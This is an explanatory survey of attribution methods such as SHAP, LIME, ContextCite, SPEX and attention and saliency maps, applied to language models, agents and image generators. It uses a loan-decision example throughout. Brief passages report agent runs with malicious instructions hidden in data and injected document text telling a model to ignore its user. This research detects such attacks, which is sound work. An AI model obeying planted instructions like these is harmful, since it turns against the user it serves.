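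*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the task as finding the decisive step that introduced the failure. Existing methods mostly either ask a powerful language model to judge the log or train a model on logs in which people have marked that step. The first approach is expensive and can be unreliable for long runs. The second needs labels that are also expensive, and experts may disagree about which step was decisive.

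Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested two simple attribution methods on agents. They collected 1,351 runs with up to 97 components each, where a component is a message, a stored memory or a tool call together with its result. A language model, with human review, labelled one earlier component as the main cause of a particular action. The first method adds the components in order and scores component i by how much it raises the log-probability of the action:

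score(i) = log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

The second, leave-one-out, deletes one component from the full log and measures how much the action's average log-probability per token falls. These are the shares of runs from AgentDojo, a set of tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, in which each method ranked the labelled cause first:

| Action to explain | Adding components in order | Leave-one-out |
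|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 35% | 60% |

The two methods do better on different kinds of action. Chen and colleagues write that the actions users asked for are easier to explain with both methods, but the leave-one-out figures are worse for those actions. One possible reason is that an agent often repeats the user's request in its later messages, so deleting the original request changes little because the repetitions are still in the log.

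The first method did worst when the agent had refused to do something unsafe. In one set of 308 such runs, it ranked the labelled cause first 13% of the time. The median distance between the cause and the refusal in that set was one component, so always picking the component just before the refusal would have matched the label about half the time or more. However, the labels are judgements about a log, not results of experiments on the agent, so when a method's answer differs from a label, either could be wrong.

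A direct test would change one component and rerun the agent from that point. But the second run may differ because of randomness alone, and the first run may have changed the systems the agent uses. If the agent has already sent the refusal letter, the bank would need a copy of its systems to repeat the run safely.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution on a text classifier with attribution on agents. The classifier was a logistic regression that sorts job adverts into IT and other work. Its word rankings stayed fairly stable when the researchers altered the text, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For agents, they had GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark six kinds of fault. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a logistic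 regression to predict success from the six marks and calculated its SHAP values.

These values showed which kinds of fault best predicted failure across runs, but not what went wrong in any one run. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that, for agents, attribution is useful only as a summary. Their experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because the six marks record whether a fault occurred but not when. The experiment does support their more modest point that SHAP explained the added regression but not the agent's own decisions.

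Any chain of programs that act on each other's results can pass an early mistake along, including agents that don't use large models. Schneider raises a similar issue for conversations, where an answer may depend on several rounds of questions and replies, so the person's messages are among its causes.

### Cases in between

Comparing large models that don't write with models that write very little helps separate the causes:

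| Assumption | Large image classifier | Language model answering yes or no | Language model writing a memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Holds | Holds for one chosen token | Fails |
| Few, fixed, named features | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sensible input after removal | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails |
| Effects roughly add up | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails |
| Same input, same output | Nearly holds | Nearly holds for probabilities | Fails with random draws |
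| Cheap queries with visible probabilities | Depends on size and access | Depends on size and access | Usually fails |
| One call | Holds | Holds | Holds unless it is part of an agent |

The image classifier already fails three of the tests because its input consists of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues found that attribution performed near chance on image classifiers, which confirms that it can do badly even on models that don't generate anything.

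A small language model can be little more than a table of word frequencies. Each step it takes in generating text is easy to explain, but a whole paragraph still has no single score to attribute to the inputs.

Asking a language model a yes-or-no question gives the analyst a number to explain again, but the analyst still has to choose which one. Suppose the bank asks whether to refuse the loan, and the model gives 30% to "yes", 20% to "no" and the rest to other openings such as "It depends". Deleting a sentence from the file lowers "yes" to 15% and "no" to 10%. This halves the probability of "yes" but leaves its share of the total for the two answers at 60%, so whether the sentence appears to matter depends on which number the analyst uses.

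The restriction also works only if the model answers immediately. If it first writes out its reasoning, the probability of "yes" depends on what it has written:

P(yes | prompt) = sum over all possible reasoning texts r of P(r | prompt) × P(yes | prompt, r)

No one can list all those texts, so the analyst has to sample them, which reintroduces randomness even though the final answer is one word.

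The bank also can't assume that an explanation of the one-word answer applies to the memo. The answer and the memo come from different prompts, and the model might answer "yes" when asked whether to refuse the loan, then write a memo that recommends approving it.

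## How well do attribution methods adapted to language models work?

Researchers have adapted SHAP, LIME and gradient methods to language models by restoring some of the assumptions that text breaks. They turn an answer into a single number, treat sentences instead of tokens as features, or add interactions to the explanation. The adapted methods work well for some questions, such as which sentence in a prompt led to a statement in the answer. For others, the results are weak or nobody has tested the methods properly.

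### Larger units and one score per answer

llmSHAP treats each symptom in a medical prompt as one feature and scores whole answers by their similarity to the original answer. A prompt with ten symptoms then has only 1,024 subsets. Naudot and colleagues checked which properties of Shapley's rule survive when those answers are random. Besides adding up to the total, the contributions should be equal for two features that have the same effect in every combination, and zero for a feature that never changes the output. They compared four ways of calculating the scores:

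| Calculation | Adds up | Equal effect, equal score | No effect, zero score | Answers needed for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley values, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three features | No | No | Yes | About 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The sliding window is a shortcut for long prompts. The analyst calculates Shapley values for three neighbouring features while leaving everything else in the prompt, moves along by one feature, and averages the results. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the scores depend on the order of the text. Suppose a model recommends refusal only if the file mentions both a high debt and a missed payment. Shapley's rule gives each half the credit. But if the file lists debt, missed payment and income in that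 order, a window of only two features gives 0.5 to the debt and 0.75 to the missed payment.

The two "yes" entries for new answers hold only if the measured outputs are exactly equal. A model that generates a new answer will often produce slightly different outputs even when the extra symptom has no influence, so an irrelevant symptom can get a small nonzero score by chance.

Naudot and colleagues tried all four calculations on gpt-4.1-mini with four to ten symptoms per prompt. They measured how closely the other three sets of scores matched the Shapley values computed with new answers. Stored answers gave the most stable match, leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms, and a window of three fell in between. The experiment did not test whether the Shapley values themselves were faithful to the model.

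TokenSHAP, an earlier method, estimates a Shapley value for each token from a random sample of token subsets. Naudot and colleagues say that this sampling is unstable and that TokenSHAP cannot score a phrase or concept as one unit.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes how multi-level methods such as MExGen score paragraphs first and then move to sentences or words. A loan file with ten paragraphs of ten sentences, each 20 words long, has 2,000 words. An analyst who splits only the top-scoring paragraph, and then only its top-scoring sentence, has 40 units to score. However, a paragraph that matters only in combination with another may get a low score at the start, and the analyst would then never look inside it.

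### Tracing a statement to the supplied text

A bank may have a narrower question than why the model wrote the whole memo. If the memo states that the applicant "has a history of late payments", a loan officer may want to know which sentence in the file produced that claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed a method for this task. It works as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into units, usually sentences, and choose a statement in the model's answer.
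2. Make a number of random versions of the text, each with about half of the sentences missing.
3. For each version, run the model to find the probability of the same statement, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
5. Use the regression's coefficients as the sentences' scores.

A score of 2.2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about nine (e^2.2 ≈ 9). The procedure resembles LIME, but it weights every altered copy equally, however much text is missing. It also avoids randomly sampling the model's output, because the model doesn't write anything new.

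Ordinary regression could not estimate scores for 98 sentences from 32 altered copies. ContextCite can, because it uses the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. It minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute values

where λ sets the price of using another sentence. This works only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and answers written by Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They counted the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of the output, and usually found only a handful, even in long texts. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible, and 32 altered copies were enough to find them.

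Removing many sentences at once also helps when the text repeats itself. Suppose both the application form and the credit report mention the missed payment, and the log-odds of the memo's statement are 2 if at least one mention is present and −2 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each mention a score of zero, because the other is still there. A linear regression on all four combinations gives each a score of 2.

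In their main evaluation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The models answered questions from one Wikipedia article, answered questions that require several documents, and summarised news. With only 32 altered copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similar wording. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are not a reliable substitute.

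The scores measure only the direct effect of a source sentence on a statement. When ContextCite explains the last sentence of an answer, it keeps the earlier sentences fixed. So if the memo has already called the applicant's debt "high", the debt figure in the file may get a low score for the recommendation, even though that figure is why the memo called the debt high. Scoring the whole memo at once includes such indirect effects, but mixes them with the effects on every other sentence.

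### Finding interactions without testing them all

ContextCite adds up the separate effects of sentences. This may be adequate for sentences, but words depend on each other more, as with "not bad" earlier. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but these scores don't show that the praise comes from the two words together.

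Their method, SPEX, rewrites the model's score as a sum over groups of words. If S is the set of words the analyst has hidden, then

score(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The sum runs over every group of words T, and F(T) is the strength of its effect. A group's term changes sign each time the analyst hides another of its words. Suppose the film review scores +1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and +1 with neither. F is then 1 for the pair and 0 for every other group, so one strength accounts for all four scores.

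SPEX can search the groups without testing each one because the strengths are sparse, meaning nearly all of them are close to zero. The analyst chooses which words to hide so that the strengths combine into 256 sums. If few groups matter, many of these sums contain just one large strength, and the remaining task is to identify which group it belongs to.

To identify the group of words behind a sum, the analyst repeats the queries after switching some words between visible and hidden. Switching "never" flips the sign of a sum only if the group behind it includes "never". Checking each word separately would take 1,000 rounds, but SPEX needs only about 50 to identify a group of up to five words. It switches words in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy lines. It then subtracts the groups it has found and searches the remaining sums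 again.

With the paper's settings, which repeat the procedure for three ways of forming the sums, this comes to roughly 38,000 runs for 1,000 words. That is far fewer than testing every group would take, but still a lot for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for 100 features at about 20,000 runs, compared with about 75 million possible groups of exactly five features.

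They reduced it about tenfold by using another regularity. If a group of three words has a strong effect, the pairs within it usually do too. The researchers listed the strongest groups in 20 samples from each of two tasks. When they dropped one word from a listed group, the smaller group was also on the list more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn such nested patterns well, because each question in a tree builds on the ones above it. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random masks, trains boosted trees to predict its scores, and uses the trees to calculate each group's strength. About 200 groups were enough to match the trees' accuracy. The trees are too large to read, but they run almost instantly, so the analyst can query them instead of the language model.

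Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, the regression behind ContextCite, on four datasets with 60 to 512 features per input. ProxySPEX predicted the effects of hiding random parts of the input about 15% to 25% better. The LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs grew, as one would expect if the remaining errors came from interactions.

The researchers demonstrated the tenfold saving on two of the four datasets, neither of which involved a generative model. They used a small classifier of film reviews for one and a model that measures how well captions fit images for the other. For the two question-answering datasets, they used Llama models with eight billion parameters and measured how improbable the original answer became. The evidence that interactions matter therefore covers generated text, but again only the probability of an answer that already exists.

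### Gradients and relevance propagation

Analysts who have access to a model's weights can attribute outputs without deleting anything. In a language model, integrated gradients applies to the numbers that represent each token. With a baseline b and the actual input x, the formula is:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope for xᵢ along the straight line from b to x

A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers that represent it. If the output is the product of two inputs that both rise from 0 to 1, each input gets a score of 0.5. Like Shapley's rule, the method divides a joint effect between the inputs without showing that it was joint. Here too, the user has to choose a baseline, and the points between it and a real token usually don't correspond to any word.

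Relevance propagation, which Bach and others introduced in 2015, starts from the output and divides its score among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received inputs of 3 and 1, it passes down 6 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer produces a score for each token. The rule is harder to apply to transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so researchers have to choose how to divide the relevance between them.

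Gradient methods don't necessarily need less computation than deletion methods. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used 25 steps for integrated gradients and 500 altered copies for LIME. Each gradient step needs an extra backward pass through the model, and they place the total computation for integrated gradients between that for LIME and SHAP.

### What a deletion test measures

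Researchers have no record of the correct attribution for a generated sentence, so they test attributions by deleting text. In the simpler of two such tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five sentences that a method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the generated statement fell. A larger fall means the method found sentences with more influence on the statement. A fall from −2 to −9 makes the statement about 1,100 times less probable.

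The other test covers all the scores, not just the highest. The researchers removed random sets of sentences, predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and compared the ranking of the predictions with that of the actual probabilities. ContextCite did well on both tests.

Kang and colleagues measured how closely an explanation predicts the actual values:

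R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Butler and colleagues note that common methods such as SHAP scored below 0 in the SPEX experiments. However, the test put SHAP at a disadvantage. A random mask hides about half the words, so a 100-word text nearly always keeps between 35 and 65. Shapley's rule gives equal weight to every subset size, including one word and 99. The LASSO learned from the same kind of half-hidden texts that the researchers used in the test. SHAP's result still shows that its scores are a poor guide to what happens when half a text is hidden.

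Texts with much of their content deleted are also unlike anything a user would submit. The output may change because the text is damaged, as with the loan file that lacked its line about debt, and a deletion test would count that change as evidence that the deleted text was important.

The researchers removed text in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut out whole sentences and describe this as a design choice. SPEX and ProxySPEX replaced each hidden word with a placeholder, and Admoni and colleagues used the token that normally fills empty space at the end of an input. An analyst can check how much the choice of method matters by repeating the test with another replacement. If the top-ranked sentence changes, the ranking depends on the replacement as well as on the file.

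Passing a deletion test is good evidence that a method predicts the model's behaviour on shortened texts, but weaker evidence about how the model used the complete text, especially if the method was itself fitted using deletions. The tests also measure only how improbable the original statement becomes, so they don't show whether the model would instead write the same thing in other words or the opposite.

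Many studies do not run a deletion test. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review from the University of Jyväskylä, started from 261 search results and kept 63 articles, 18 of them reviews and 45 empirical studies. Most of the empirical studies used existing methods such as SHAP and LIME or modified versions of them, and thirteen included techniques that nobody had evaluated. The numbers that studies did report often measured the model's performance rather than the quality of the explanation.

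Some of the studies explained classification rather than generation. In one, researchers used LIME and SHAP on a version of the language model Mistral-7B that they had tuned to detect online harassment. In another, researchers used heat maps to show how a classifier told generated images from real ones. Both models return a class, so the older methods fit them quite well.

The review concludes that additive explanations cannot meaningfully reflect how generative models work. ContextCite's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for identifying which sentences made a statement probable. The review covers only peer-reviewed work up to April 2025, and its search required terms for both "explainable AI" and "generative AI", so it probably missed papers that call their subject attribution in language models.

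### The same loans, scored by language models and boosted trees

The most direct comparison with traditional models gives both kinds of model the same table of data. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used three financial tasks:

- predicting which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, from 20 features
- predicting which of 79,206 loans borrowers would repay, from 21 features such as income and debt-to-income ratio
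- predicting which of 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would not renew their licences, from 15 features.

The study tested four open language models from 2024, each with three to nine billion parameters. Each prompt listed the names and values of one case's features and asked for a probability, without giving any examples. The traditional model was LightGBM, a standard boosted-tree program that learns from past cases.

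This design restores several assumptions. The features are few and named, and the output is one number, even though the language model writes it as text. The researchers could use ordinary SHAP software on both kinds of model.

It still required a lot of computation. They explained 250 cases per task and model. For each case, they added the features in four random orders and filled in absent features from five typical cases. A loan with 21 features needed about 440 runs of the language model. They estimated that KernelSHAP would need roughly 2,200. The whole study took about 1.3 million runs.

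The researchers also asked each language model, feature by feature, whether the feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the classification. They asked once for the label alone and once for the label with a short explanation. To check the labels, they calculated the correlation between each feature's values and its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

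These are the results for loan repayment, where the comparison of directions covers the 12 numeric features:

| Model | AUC | Own claims that match SHAP | Own claims, with an explanation | Same direction as LightGBM | Rank agreement with LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.28 |
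| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0.19 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen good loan a higher probability than a randomly chosen bad one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rank agreement is 1 if two models rank the features in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The language models were not good at these tasks. AlMarri and colleagues write that performance was consistently above chance, but on the licence task Llama and Qwen had AUCs of 0.44 and 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5. The paper does not report LightGBM's accuracy, so readers can't tell how much better the boosted trees were.

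The language models and LightGBM also used the features differently. Across the three tasks, their SHAP values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect 55% to 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Average rank agreement ranged from −0.19 for licences to 0.15 for loans.

LightGBM had learned from the data, whereas the language models had only the feature names and whatever they had picked up about finance in training. Two models that reach their predictions in different ways should get different attributions, so the disagreement is not evidence that SHAP failed. Agreement with LightGBM is also not a measure of quality, because on the loan data Gemma was the most accurate language model but agreed least with LightGBM on direction.

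The models' claims about themselves did not match their SHAP values well. Over all tasks and models, 69 of 188 labels (37%) matched, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among three labels. Asking for an explanation raised the number of matches to 78 (41%). AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement consistent, and each model's average over the three tasks did rise. But in the 12 combinations of model and task, agreement rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

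The mismatches included influential features. On the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral each described the feature with its largest SHAP values as having a positive impact, but higher values of that feature lowered the model's predicted risk. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that these descriptions reflect the wording of feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities". They propose testing this by replacing the names with neutral labels, but did not run that experiment.

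The poor match may also be due to how the study asked for and scored the claims. The prompt asked about a feature's impact "on the classification task", so a model could call an informative feature "positive" because it helps the classification, even if it lowers the predicted probability. The claims also described each feature in general, not its effect in a particular case. The correlation treats a feature as neutral if both low and high values raise the risk. The study is good evidence that a bank should not accept such claims without checking them, but it probably understates how well the models could describe themselves if asked more precisely.

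The researchers ran SHAP on models with billions of parameters, so size alone did not prevent it, but they first had to remove open-ended text generation by reducing the task to a few features and one number. They did not test whether the resulting values were faithful, for example by changing the top-ranked features and measuring the effect. They acknowledge that a different set of typical cases or more random orders could change the values, and that the models are sensitive to the order and phrasing of the features. The regression's output, by contrast, does not depend on whether income or debt comes first on the form.

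### Do an answer and its explanation rely on the same words?

Admoni and colleagues used attribution to compare a model's answers with its explanations of them. They gave Llama models with three and eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions, recorded each answer, and then had the model write five different explanations of it. For the answer and for each explanation, they calculated how much each word of the question contributed to the text's log-probability. If the two sets of scores rank the words similarly, the answer and the explanation relied on similar parts of the question.

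Earlier work on this comparison covered about 100 examples, because SHAP takes more than four minutes per example. Admoni and colleagues used LIME and integrated gradients instead, and collected over 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations.

The agreement was low. On a dataset of common-sense questions, the larger model's average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement also varied a lot among the five explanations of the same answer. With LIME, the worst explanation averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Scores were almost the same for correct and incorrect answers, so a consistent explanation did not indicate that the answer was correct.

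Still, when three annotators rated 80 of the explanations for plausibility, those from the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3.

The researchers then tried to improve this agreement. For each question, they paired the explanation that agreed best with the answer's attributions with the one that agreed worst, and trained the model to prefer the better one. On the common-sense questions, this raised the larger model's average correlation with LIME from 0.18 to 0.21, and the worst-case average from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training only on the better explanations lowered the average correlation to 0.11. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, the worst-case correlation rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

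The improvements also depended on the attribution method. Training a model to be more consistent according to LIME generally did not make it more consistent according to integrated gradients, or vice versa. When the researchers ranked the same five explanations with both methods, the two rankings had the same top explanation about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. Two random rankings of five items would agree about as much on average, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

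The scores are hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. If two reasonable methods disagree about which explanation is the most consistent, a low score might reflect a misleading explanation or a poor attribution. Even perfect agreement would show only that two texts depended on the same words, and an explanation could depend on the word "debt" and still describe its role wrongly.

### Where the adapted methods help

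The strongest results concern text supplied to the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, such as telling the model to ignore its user and say something else. When an instruction changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. A bank could use this to check loan files that contain applicants' documents. A person still has to decide whether the top-ranked sentence is an attack, because ordinary evidence can be just as influential.

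Attribution can also help find errors. ContextCite finds the sentences that made a statement more probable, whether or not they support it. If the memo claims "a history of late payments" and the top-ranked sentence mentions one payment that arrived a day late, the officer can see that the memo exaggerates. A search for supporting evidence might have found nothing, leaving the source of the error unknown. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the top-ranked sentences than when given the whole text. Writing a new answer from those sentences alone also improved accuracy.

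These methods can't explain the influence of the model's training. If no sentence in the file gets a high score, the statement may come from general knowledge, a stereotype about borrowers, or random sampling, and the scores don't distinguish between these. They also don't show why a sentence had its effect. An applicant who learns that the debt figure raised the probability of "refuse" still doesn't know what level of debt would have been acceptable, or whether the model treats other applicants the same way. To find out, the bank would have to change the figure in the file and generate new memos, for her and for other applicants.

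## Why do pictures of a large model explain less?

A bar chart of the loan regression shows the whole calculation in three bars. An equivalent picture of a large language model would be too big for anyone to read. GPT-3, whose design OpenAI published, has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each. Each head produces its own map of how strongly each token draws on the others, so one prompt yields 9,216 maps. For a 1,000-token prompt, these maps hold about 4.6 billion attention weights. Looking at each map for ten seconds would take more than 25 hours, and attention is only part of what the model computes.

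Any readable picture of such a model is therefore a selection or a summary, and it explains an output only if it keeps what determined that output. Plots for boosted trees are summaries too, but the analyst knows what each one averages over. For large networks, researchers have had to test experimentally whether a picture is faithful to the model.

### What an attention map shows

A head turns each token's numbers into three new lists, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

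weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of each list. The sum covers every token m that token i can draw on. The weights for one token are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value list by its weight, adds up the results and passes on the total.

An attention map shows these weights as a grid. In the loan prompt, one head might give "missed" a weight of 0.7 at the position of "payment". The map looks like an attribution, and it takes no extra runs because the model computes the weights anyway.

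However, the map leaves out the values. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and "missed" a weight of 0.1, but the value is 0.1 for the comma and 5 for "missed" (using single numbers instead of lists). The comma then contributes 0.09 and "missed" contributes 0.5. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed fixes for attention-based explanations, including one that accounts for the size of the values. Also, after the first layer, the numbers at the position of "missed" contain information from other words, so a large weight there in layer 50 may have little to do with "missed" itself.

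### The dispute over attention maps

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should not be treated as explanations. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top, so each text had only one attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, describe Jain and Wallace's two main experiments and respond to them.

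In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed well with each other but not with the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this result convincing.

In the second, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They easily found such weights on many datasets. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, none of them can faithfully explain it.

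Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no trained model had produced those alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the classifier returns one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a map can be one valid explanation among several.

They then ran their own tests, first checking whether the networks needed attention at all. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Giving every word the same weight lowered the score by less than 0.01 on two sets of news articles, so they could not use those articles to test whether attention explains anything. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

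In another test, they took the attention weights from a trained network and gave them to a simpler network that reads each word without its context. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, they should help the simpler network too. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
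| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial attention network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial network in the last row is a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it on all the texts together to minimise

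difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are measured from the original network, and λ sets how much the second one counts. On the long film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, but its attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.693.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy it is to change the maps, but they confirm that networks can have different maps and still make nearly the same predictions. They warn researchers against treating attention as the only faithful explanation. The table also shows that trained attention weights usually contain useful information about the words. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the results, and Wiegreffe and Pinter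 say that what counts depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

The experiments used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language models, but later work also supports a cautious view of attention. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who deleted words and recorded how soon the classifier changed its decision. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked the words better than using the weight alone. Attention weights were also unreliable in the ContextCite experiments. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods exist for measuring importance.

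Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the attention weights on the sentences of a legal case to explain a model's predictions of which statutes are relevant. It checks these weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and seeing how the predictions change.

Large models make the problem worse because they have so many maps that someone has to choose which to show. Suppose the bank suspects that the applicant's debt figure led the model to write "high". If just 1% of GPT-3's roughly 9,200 maps linked the two by chance, the bank could print any of those 92 maps as evidence.

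### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map colours an image by how much each pixel matters to a classifier's output. The simplest version shows the gradient for each pixel. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. GradCAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, where each position represents a region of the image instead of a single pixel.

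Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether such maps depend on the model they are supposed to explain:

- **Random weights:** replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Random labels:** shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised them.

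If a map explains what the network learned, it should change in both tests. A small regression passes the first automatically, because its gradient is its list of coefficients.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image itself remains visible in the map. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

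Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that some of these failures may come from the choice of images. Photographs in standard datasets often contain one centred object. A trained network should rely on that object, but an untrained network may also respond to it most strongly because there is little else in the picture. The two networks' saliency maps could then look alike even if the method works.

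To tell the two explanations apart, they built tasks in which the right map should look different. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After they tuned a network on such pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, but for an untrained network, it highlighted both halves. In another, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing, and the maps again changed with training.

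Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the model, at least on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A misleading map could also pass it, because passing shows only that a map responds to the model in some way. Their experiments do not contradict the warning against judging maps by eye. On an ordinary photograph, a map can look convincing just because it outlines the main object.

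### Heat maps for image generators

An image generator returns a whole picture instead of one score, so a gradient method would need a backward pass for every pixel at every step. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels made in 50 steps, that is about 13 million passes. *What the DAAM* (2022) gives this as a reason for not using gradients. It also reports that even small changes to the input produced significantly different images, which makes deletion methods hard to apply.

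DAAM, short for Diffusion Attentive Attribution Maps, uses attention instead. At each denoising step, a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion combines the prompt with the unfinished image through cross-attention, which scores every pair of word and image patch from 0 to 1. DAAM enlarges each word's grids of scores to the size of the image and adds them up across heads, layers and steps to make one heat map per word. For the prompt "a bicycle beside a red car", the map for "bicycle" should be brightest where the bicycle is.

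*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) writes the result as an average:

DAAM map = average over heads of (average over steps of the head's attention map)

Averaging hides differences between steps. Suppose "bicycle" has a weight of 0.6 on the left of the image for the first 25 steps and zero for the last 25, while its weight on the right is 0.3 throughout. Both sides average 0.3, so the heat map cannot show that the word's influence on the left ended halfway through. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) displays the maps step by step instead. It also shows where two words compete for the same part of the image.

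Averaging over attention heads can also hide differences between them, because some heads may respond mostly to colours and others to objects. *Selective Aggregation* scores each head by how strongly it responds to words for different visual concepts, and combines only selected heads.

Other causes never appear in the heat map. The generator starts from random noise, so the bicycle may be on the left only because of the particular noise it started from. The software that converts the prompt into numbers also mixes information between words, so the map for "car" may partly reflect "red".

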